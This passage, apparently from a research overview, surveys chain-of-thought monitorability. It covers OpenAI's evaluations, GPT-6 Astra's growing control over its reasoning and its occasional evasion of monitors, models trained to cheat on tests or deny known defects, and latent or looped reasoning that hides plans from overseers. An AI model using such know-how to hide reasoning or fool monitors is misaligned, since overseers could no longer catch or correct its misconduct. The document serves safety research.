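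On this view, hint tests reveal little about plans that are too hard to form without text. Emmons and colleagues argued that written reasoning becomes monitorable when a model needs it to reach the answer, and that live monitoring depends more on monitorability than on faithfulness. This would support the safety argument's premise that dangerous plans require text, because the difficulty that forces a model to write would also make its writing informative. But Bürger and colleagues found that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its text to reach the answer.

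An earlier paper by much of the group behind *Monitorability Is Trainable* explains mathematically why this is possible. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output. Let Y be the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats. If Y depends only on the prompt and the output, then

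I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is the information the chain of thought gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. On the right, I(Y; Z | X) is the part about cheating and I(O; Z | Y, X) is the rest. If a model needs its text to produce the output, the left side is above zero, but the part about cheating can still be zero. For example, a chain of thought might determine which algorithm a program uses but contain no sign of whether the program cheats.

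The paper also proves that reading the text can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)). If the text carried 0.02 units of information about cheating, measured with natural logarithms, the gain could not exceed 20 percentage points. Real monitors do worse than ideal ones, either because they misread what the text implies about the output or because they can't tell whether an output has the property being monitored. The judges who accepted the impossible overflow probably failed for the second reason, since they could see the output.

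### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations of monitorability, with 24 environments in total, which Guan, Wang and colleagues present in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each, a monitor answers a question about what another model did, and the researchers compare its reply with what actually happened. The evaluations are of three types:

- *Intervention* tests change something in the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
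- *Process* tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires one of two theorems, and ask the monitor which steps the model took.
- *Outcome-property* tests ask the monitor to predict something that researchers can check in the output, such as whether a program cheats.

In its basic form, the score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything catches every case of cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72.

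OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable, and models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Monitorability varied by subject and was very low on Scruples, a set of ethical judgements that OpenAI used to test whether models were just agreeing with the user. Monitorability rose early in two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little, but OpenAI stresses that these are only two data points. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning can raise monitorability, and links the rise to responses becoming less varied. It found consistently lower monitorability on harder tasks. This counts against the idea that difficulty makes reasoning easier to monitor, although a task that is hard for a small model may still be far easier than a dangerous plan.

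OpenAI also studied how model size affects monitorability. It trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied a hundredfold, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks. A small model that writes more can match a larger one's performance and be easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger network does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can take place in its activations.

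OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for the extra computation needed to match a large model's performance with a smaller one, and also for the performance lost by not spending that computation on the large model. Suppose a large model solves 70% of a set of problems with 1,000 tokens of reasoning each, and a small model needs 6,000 tokens to do as well. If each of the small model's tokens takes a quarter as much computation, the small model uses 1.5 times as much computation overall, so the tax is 50%. With the same computation, the large model could generate 1,500 tokens per problem. If that let it solve 73% of the problems, the tax measured as lost performance would be three percentage points.

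OpenAI trained each model in the family only once, and one of them did not fit the trend, so chance may have affected the comparison. The company tested the models' ability on mathematics, science and programming tasks that resembled their training, and did not count the time users would spend waiting for longer reasoning. Each monitorability test covers only one aspect of a model's reasoning, and models may recognize the artificial situations as tests. As models become better behaved, the tests will also produce fewer examples of misconduct for monitors to detect.

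Asking a model follow-up questions may give a monitor more text to read. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had used the hint, and let the monitor read the new chain of thought. The questions helped most when the original reasoning had been short. They helped less when the monitor could read only the answers, which matches Young's finding that answers often omit what the reasoning mentions. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

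### Control over written reasoning

These tests could make monitoring look more reliable than it is if models learned to shape their reasoning for the monitor. This is hard to test directly because current models have little reason to evade a monitor, and a model that fails to evade one when asked may be honest or unreliable. Chen and colleagues therefore measured whether models could follow simple instructions about their chain of thought. Their test, CoT-Control, pairs over 14,000 problems with instructions to leave something out of the reasoning, add something to it or change its style.

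Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in only 2.7% of its chains of thought, but in 61.9% of its final answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reports scores between 0.1% and 15.4% across 13 models. The models evidently understood the instructions, because they often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking them and continued anyway. Telling the models someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most 4 percentage points.

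OpenAI found these low scores reassuring because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't keep a plan out of that reasoning. The models also had less control when they reasoned for longer or worked on harder problems. Chen and colleagues report that models had less control over chains of thought they needed for a correct answer. This supports part of Emmons and colleagues' argument because it suggests that models can more easily change text they don't need.

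The test is only an indirect measure of what overseers want to know, since a model's ability to write in lowercase on request may be a poor predictor of its ability to disguise an aim of its own. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that models with more control over additions and style tended to be more monitorable, while those better at leaving things out were often less so. OpenAI said it did not understand why scores on the test were low or know whether they would stay low.

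### GPT-6 Astra

The scores had risen by September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of such chains, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. OpenAI compared chains of similar length because longer ones are harder to control, and Astra's tend to be shorter, which would otherwise have given it an advantage. These figures cover only the question-answering parts of the test and one range of lengths, so they aren't directly comparable with the March scores. The comparison between the three models is sound, however, and shows a large and sudden increase.

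In one example, the models were told to alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout their reasoning while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 discussed the instruction at length and then broke it. Sol switched mostly to mathematical symbols but didn't follow the instruction either, while Astra followed it from the first word. All three chose the right answer.

OpenAI does not know why Astra has so much control. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike the open model's in the March study. OpenAI is fairly confident it did not significantly reward or penalize the chains of thought directly, and it doesn't believe changes in the model's architecture are responsible. It found that control rose together with the ability to work without writing. It later named some possible causes in its November study.

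OpenAI treats greater control as an early warning sign, not as evidence that Astra is deceiving anyone. When its researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says concerns about evasion rest largely on such tests, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task requires. A critical review on LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that the evidence doesn't justify some of OpenAI's confidence about what Astra cannot do.

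Monitorability also fell in tests that gave Astra no reason to hide anything. Using the December evaluations and three newer ones, OpenAI found that monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths. Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. Concealment therefore isn't needed to explain most of the decline, because a model that can do a task with less writing gives a monitor less to read.

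The gap remained in a few environments. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers overall, but Astra's reasoning justified each answer on grounds that sounded independent of the opinion. Turpin and colleagues found the same failure in 2023. Astra's final answers did mention the opinion more often than Sol's. Monitors given only actions and answers generally did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of this to faults in the tests. Monitors given everything generally did worse.

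This decline complicates the evidence that Astra behaves better. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models, and a monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. If the monitor missed more misconduct in Astra's responses, that could explain part of the difference. Astra's reasoning also mentioned more often than Sol's that the task might be a test, but Astra still did better when OpenAI removed those cases. OpenAI cautions that the lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider the limits of its monitoring.

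If monitorability keeps falling like this in future models, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misconduct. It says it will not accept a decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to unfamiliar situations. Its possible remedies include monitoring activations and training models in ways that make them easier to monitor.

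### Training for monitorability

*Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes rewarding a chain of thought for making the model's own output more predictable. The reward uses no monitor's verdict and no labels of misconduct, because training a model to write only approved reasoning could teach it to hide its other reasoning, as Lanham warned.

For each prompt *x*, the model produces *n* pairs, each consisting of a chain of thought *z* and an output *o*. The software then calculates how probable each output is after its own chain of thought, and how probable it is on average after all *n* chains. The reward for pair *i* is

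rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose a model writes two chains of thought, and its first output is a single token with a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If both chains were empty talk and the token had a probability of 0.5 after either, the reward would be zero.

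A model might earn this reward by linking its text to its outputs through an invented code that no human could read. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalize the model for changing the outputs that follow a given chain of thought, so the text has to keep roughly its earlier meaning. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the chains, so that training focuses on the rest.

They tested the method on models they had deliberately made harder to monitor. One was a Qwen model they had trained to write programs that pass the visible tests while a monitor reads its reasoning. Another, based on GPT-OSS-120B, had learned from invented documents to deny known product defects and to write less openly about doing so. In the table, the results after the new training are averages over several training runs.

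| Model and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer: solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programmer: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Programmer: honest work that it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer support: denials of a known defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

On the combined rates, cheating that the monitor missed fell from about 85% of the programmer's solutions to 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% of the customer-support replies to under 2%. Much of this improvement came from better behaviour rather than franker accounts of bad behaviour. The proportion of the programmer's solutions that were correct rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mainly because the programmer began to write chains of thought that already led to correct programs.

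In a third test, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which lowered its monitorability on a set of science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. Their method recovered 56% of that small loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

The method also helped with a small DeepSeek model that nobody had degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors became better at predicting from the text whether the model would respond unsafely. On one set, a monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75%. Other experiments looked for passages of reasoning that measurably changed the probability of the final answer. After training, more chains of thought contained at least one such passage, but the increases were within statistical uncertainty. The chains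 also became longer, roughly doubling in one set of tests, so developers who adopted the method might face another monitorability tax.

The reward also has little effect on an agent that makes the same bad decision whatever it writes. If a harmful payment is equally likely after every chain of thought, the two terms in the formula cancel and the reward is zero. This would be a problem for models like Astra that can do more and more without text. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee a model won't selectively conceal its reasoning. They haven't yet tested whether the gains persist after later training or under pressure to evade a monitor, or whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

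## Reasoning moved from text into activations

Written reasoning takes a lot of computation because the network has to run once for every token, and a chain of thought can be thousands of tokens long. Developers could avoid much of this computation by moving the reasoning into activations, which researchers call internalization, but monitors would then have less to read. Researchers have tried training ordinary models to skip steps, letting models reason in vectors instead of words, and running the same layers several times before each word.

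### Training away the steps

Suppose a school buys 3 boxes of 40 pencils and shares them equally among 8 classes. A model trained on such problems writes 3 × 40 = 120, then 120 ÷ 8 = 15, then the answer. In 2024, Deng, Choi and Shieber proposed removing such steps gradually. Developers first train the model with both steps, then leave out the first, so it has to work out the 120 in its activations before writing the second. Once it can do that, they leave out the second step too, and the model has to answer 15 immediately.

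Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes this as folding several steps of reasoning into one forward pass. The network gains no layers, so it is still limited to what one pass can compute, but it learns to use more of that capacity. Moving the reasoning gradually probably helps because each stage adds only a little unwritten reasoning. Training a model to answer immediately from the start can work much less well. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems. It solved 25.5% of them when trained to answer immediately and 61.9% when trained to write the steps.

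### Reasoning in vectors

At the end of an ordinary forward pass, the software reduces the network's final activations to a single token. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced a method that skips this reduction. They called it Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It feeds the final activations straight back into the network as its next input. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, define a step of this kind as

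hₖ₊₁ = F(x, hₖ)

where x is the question, hₖ is the network's state after k steps and F is one forward pass. After a number of these steps, the model returns to ordinary text and writes its answer.

A vector can carry much more information than a word. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 64,000 bits, although a network could not use all of them reliably. A model that plans an ambulance's route in words has to name either the bridge or the tunnel before it continues. A vector could represent both, and Xu and Sato cite research in which Coconut explores several lines of reasoning at once. One disadvantage of vectors is that they don't round small errors away at every step, as text does.

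Redwood Research explains why such vectors may be harder to read than even heavily trained text. Training can calculate how a slight change to a vector would have improved the answer, which it can't do for a token because a token can't change slightly. It therefore adjusts the vectors directly towards whatever is most useful to the next pass, and nothing ties them to meanings that people would recognize.

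Ferreira and colleagues studied two later versions of the method. CODI trains one model both to write out its steps and to use vectors instead, and makes its activations just before the answer more similar in the two cases. SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding vector. CODI solved 55.5% of the mathematics problems and SIM-CoT solved 56.1%. By that measure, a few vectors provided more than four fifths of the benefit of writing out the steps.

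### Running the layers again

A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. The Decoder's *Huginn* describes an early example. During training, the software ran the model's central block of layers a random number of times, from 1 to 64, with small numbers more common. The finished model could use more passes on harder problems, and it beat several open models with twice as many parameters on mathematics tests. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) adds loops to models after pretraining, so developers may not have to start from scratch. It also points out that extra passes, unlike extra tokens, take up no more memory.

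In Coconut, the final state of one step becomes the input to the next, so the model can take as many reasoning steps without writing anything as the developer allows. A looped transformer normally starts again from the bottom layer after each token, which limits how much it can compute between tokens.

Redwood Research measures this limit as opaque serial depth, an idea from Google DeepMind. It is the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can carry out without the information passing through readable text. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

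depth = L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and n is the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, d = 8,192 and n = 131,072, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. The table applies Redwood Research's rules to this network.

| How the network reasons | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Writes its steps | 5,160 |
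| Answers directly after training removed the steps | 5,160 |
| Runs all its layers four times per token | 20,640 |
| Reasons in 1,000 successive vectors | 5,160,000 |

According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. A developer can calculate depth before training begins, so it is a practical basis for disclosure or an agreed limit. However, the first two rows have the same depth, even though the second network carries out internally the reasoning that the first writes down. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to report depth alongside direct tests of silent reasoning and monitorability.

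### What each can compute

Xu and Sato compare the methods by treating a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which need the results of others. A knockout tournament with 1,024 players is such a network, with 1,023 matches in 10 rounds. A model that writes its reasoning can record the winners one match at a time, which takes 1,023 steps. A model that reasons in vectors or loops can decide every match in a round at once, so it needs only ten iterations. In their proof, this model can grow with the number of matches, so it saves steps by being larger.

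A single forward pass can decide several matches, so the example doesn't prove that writing needs 1,023 steps. Xu and Sato therefore compare what latent and written reasoning can solve in the same number of steps. For an input of n tokens and about (log n)ᵏ steps, latent reasoning solves exactly the problems that circuits of reasonable size and a depth of about (log n)ᵏ can solve. Written reasoning is limited to problems that such circuits can solve with a depth of about (log n)ᵏ⁻¹.

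With a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so k = 2 gives 400 steps. The 400 written steps split into 20 blocks of 20, and a fixed-depth circuit can compute each block. Ignoring constant factors, the written steps give a depth of about 20, while 400 latent steps give a depth of 400. The gap is real only if deeper circuits can solve more problems than shallow ones, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

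Written reasoning has an advantage on problems where random sampling helps. For example, it is usually infeasible to count exactly how many ways five colours can fill a map so that no neighbouring countries match, but random samples can give a good estimate. A model that reasons in writing can draw such samples because it picks its tokens at random, whereas latent reasoning as Xu and Sato define it always gives the same result for the same input. They prove that a model that reasons in writing can approximately sample from some distributions that a latent one can't. This advantage comes from the randomness rather than the words, so a latent model with a source of random numbers might recover it.

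Earlier research that Xu and Sato cite showed that looped transformers can do everything that written reasoning without random choices can do, in the same number of iterations. So in principle, a coherent plan of any length could form without text if a developer allowed enough loops. But these theorems show only that suitable weights exist, possibly for a different network at each input length, and not that training would find them.

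### The reports about Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with looped layers, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that OpenAI researchers accused the publication of causing undue alarm and said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. The researchers did not deny using it.

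OpenAI's most specific statement came from Pachocki, who, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, wrote on social media that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not say how many loops the models use, and OpenAI has never published how many layers GPT-4 has. Neither OpenAI's safety overview for Astra nor Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) mentions looping.

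Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried more about later models than about Astra. Greenblatt noted that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for the number of loops and OpenAI had set it low for now. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

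Companies have commercial reasons to move more reasoning from text into activations. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning would also make it harder for rivals to train their own models on a company's chains of thought.

Astra still writes chains of thought, so some of the alarm rested on a misunderstanding. Kahn says that the only readable output of a looped transformer is its final answer, which would be true of a model that did all its reasoning in loops. Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that repeating layers adds computation before each token, as a larger model would, and does not suppress written reasoning. A 32-layer network that runs twice is no deeper than a 64-layer network that runs once, which few people would have objected to.

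It is unclear how much doubling a model's depth would matter. Redwood Research says that doubling depth by looping would equal years of growth in ordinary models. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without written reasoning. If that held for loops, doubling the depth would make the tasks about six times as long. According to the post, loops would probably add less than real layers do, since they reuse the same weights. But the post also cites an estimate that a network needs six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors, in which case doubling the depth would matter much less.

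The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra and estimated that, without writing any reasoning, it could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 30 minutes. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's general ability would have suggested five to nine minutes. The institute warned that the test problems might have appeared in Astra's training data, which may explain part of the difference.

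OpenAI's researchers don't think looping explains why Astra is harder to monitor. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributes the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence and not to architectural changes. Pachocki's essay adds that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and that OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Extra layers seem to let a model do longer tasks without writing out its reasoning, so it would be surprising if looping had no effect. OpenAI could measure the effect by testing Astra with fewer loops, if the model still works that way.

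It is also uncertain whether future models will use more loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-written literature summary, according to which the largest published looped model has 20 billion parameters and uses only two loops, while the much smaller Huginn averaged 32 in training. If many loops turn out to be a poor use of computing power, developers will have little reason to add them.

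### A world model or more shortcuts

A model that no longer writes out its reasoning steps may have connected the facts internally, or it may have memorized the answers that the steps used to produce. The locality account of Prystawski and colleagues gives a reason to expect memorization when training removes the steps, because each training example then puts a question directly beside its answer. The model can learn that link without learning how the intermediate facts connect the question to the answer.

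A model is less likely to memorize answers in arithmetic, which has far too many possible questions, than in a set of facts about a few hundred people, where memorizing is easy. The closest evidence comes from Balesni and colleagues, who trained models to answer immediately about some invented trios. The models still couldn't combine separately learned facts about the other trios. Removing written steps gradually might have worked better, but they did not try it.

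Looping gives more reason to expect real connections. Running the same layers twice fixed the failures of Zhang and colleagues' small network. Because both passes used the same weights, the network could look up a fact in the second step even if it had learned that fact only as a first step. A model that works this way has less need to store each combination of facts separately.

Tests by Ferreira and colleagues suggest that reasoning in vectors can be fragile. The researchers added a sentence in which the user guessed the answer, always correctly. The table shows the models' accuracy with and without this hint, before any training to use hints.

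| Model | Mathematics, no hint → hint | Everyday questions, no hint → hint |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 25.5% → 47.5% | 68.3% → 75.0% |
| Writes its steps | 61.9% → 58.7% | 62.9% → 86.4% |
| CODI | 55.5% → 30.7% | 66.4% → 67.4% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1% → 29.5% | 64.4% → 66.4% |

Adding a sentence that gave the right answer nearly halved the latent models' scores in mathematics, though it did not lower their scores on the everyday questions. A model with a stable internal picture of the problem should have been able to handle one extra sentence. But these were small models trained on a single format, and the sentence may have been unlike anything in their training data.

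A better test would change one fact and check whether the model applies the change everywhere. Researchers could train a model to plan routes through an invented city without writing out its reasoning, then teach it in a separate sentence that one bridge has closed. A model with an internal map should stop using the bridge in every route, including routes between places that never appeared together in training, while one that had memorized routes would keep using it. With a looped model, researchers could also increase the number of loops and see whether it can plan longer routes than any in its training data. Success would probably mean that the model had learned a step it can repeat, although it could still be applying that step to a faulty map.

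### Monitoring reasoning that nobody can read

When a model reasons in vectors, an overseer can still examine its activations or try to translate them into words. Ferreira and colleagues tested these methods by asking monitors to detect when a model had relied on a hint. They counted a case as reliance if adding the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The hints were correct, so a model could reach the same answer without them, and a monitor couldn't succeed just by checking whether the answer matched the hint.

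Because the original models differed greatly in how often they used hints, the researchers trained all four types to use them until each scored at least 93% with a hint and about the same as before without one. They repeated this training three times for each type and tested versions saved along the way. The monitors included Alibaba's Qwen3-14B reading the written steps, language models trained to classify the text, and a probe trained on the activations behind the answer. The researchers measured how often a monitor gave a higher score to a case where the model relied on the hint than to a case where it didn't. Guessing would give 50%.

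The probe was the most consistent monitor across tasks and types of model, so the activations behind the answer retained signs of the hint regardless of how the model had reasoned. On mathematics problems, reading the steps could work as well as the probe, because the steps sometimes led to a different number from the answer. In the pencil problem, for example, steps that lead to 12 followed by an answer of 15 would reveal that the model had used the hint. The steps were less informative on everyday questions, where many explanations can support the same answer.

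The researchers also translated the vectors into text, partly with SIM-CoT's decoder. Monitors trained on these translations matched the probe in mathematics but not on everyday questions. On a new set of problems, the monitors kept most of their performance in mathematics but did worse on everyday questions.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, in their setup, monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's activations than on whether the reasoning was written. This is encouraging for detecting when a model follows a hint, but following a hint takes almost no reasoning, and a long silent plan could be much harder to detect. They also trained the probe on labelled examples of the behaviour they were looking for, which a company can't do for a kind of misconduct it has never seen.

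Written reasoning lets investigators find things they didn't know to look for. Greenblatt says the investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on chains of thought and would have been greatly undermined if the reasoning had been latent. A probe for hints would not have revealed that hundreds of agents were trying to understand a scorer. Outside investigators also need a company's permission to examine activations, whereas a transcript is easy to hand over.

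Methods that put activations into words might restore some of this open-ended reading. Redwood Research describes one such method, the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented in May 2026. One part of the autoencoder turns activations into a passage of text, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that text. DiffusionGemma reasons partly in vectors, and Google DeepMind researchers report that they can often work out what its hidden states represent.

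Text that allows the activations to be rebuilt accurately may still mistranslate them. If training rewards the text only for allowing this reconstruction, the words can become an arbitrary code that merely looks like English. Redwood Research doubts that such methods can fully replace written reasoning and expects them to become less effective as models grow. Pachocki is more hopeful about combining the two, with monitors that read the text and have direct access to the network's activations.

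### Pushing reasoning back into text

A developer could instead limit how much a model can reason silently. A smaller model can do less silent reasoning but needs more computation to match a larger one's performance, and OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes keeping the large network and letting it stop early on easy tokens. When the next word is obvious, an ordinary network still runs all its layers and can use the spare computation to prepare for later words. Stopping early removes that opportunity, which is meant to make the model write down what it would otherwise have prepared silently.

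The researchers added small switches to every fifth layer of a DeepSeek reasoning model with 28 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Each switch gives the probability of stopping there. If eₖ is that probability once the network has reached switch k, the overall chance of stopping at switch k is

P(k) = eₖ × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₖ₋₁)

If the network has a 0.2 probability of stopping when it reaches the first switch and 0.5 when it reaches the second, it stops at the second 40% of the time. In the first stage of training, the network learns to stop where an intermediate layer's prediction is already close to the full network's. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for stopping even earlier while still solving the task.

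The researchers published findings only from the first stage. They were still developing the second and had early results from it. They tried several settings, where a lower number meant stopping earlier, and had GPT-5 rate how coherent the model's text was on 50 school mathematics problems.

| Setting | Tokens that stop early | Layers saved | Coherence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 8.9 |
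| 4.0 | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| 1.0 | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 8.1% | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 |

The researchers chose the setting of 1.0, which saved on average fewer than two of the 28 layers per token and noticeably worsened the text. At the most aggressive setting, the model wrote almost nothing coherent. The second stage of training might improve this trade-off, but these results don't yet show any reasoning moving into the text. They acknowledge that the model might learn to write filler that gives it more computing time, while it makes the real decision in the first few layers.

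Early stopping also lowers the average depth but not the maximum, so the network can still use all its layers on a difficult token, where a hidden step in a plan would most likely occur. The researchers hope that companies will adopt the design because it saves computation, but longer chains of thought could cancel out the saving. After training, developers could also adjust how readily the model stops, so a company under pressure to improve performance could loosen the restriction as easily as it could add loops.
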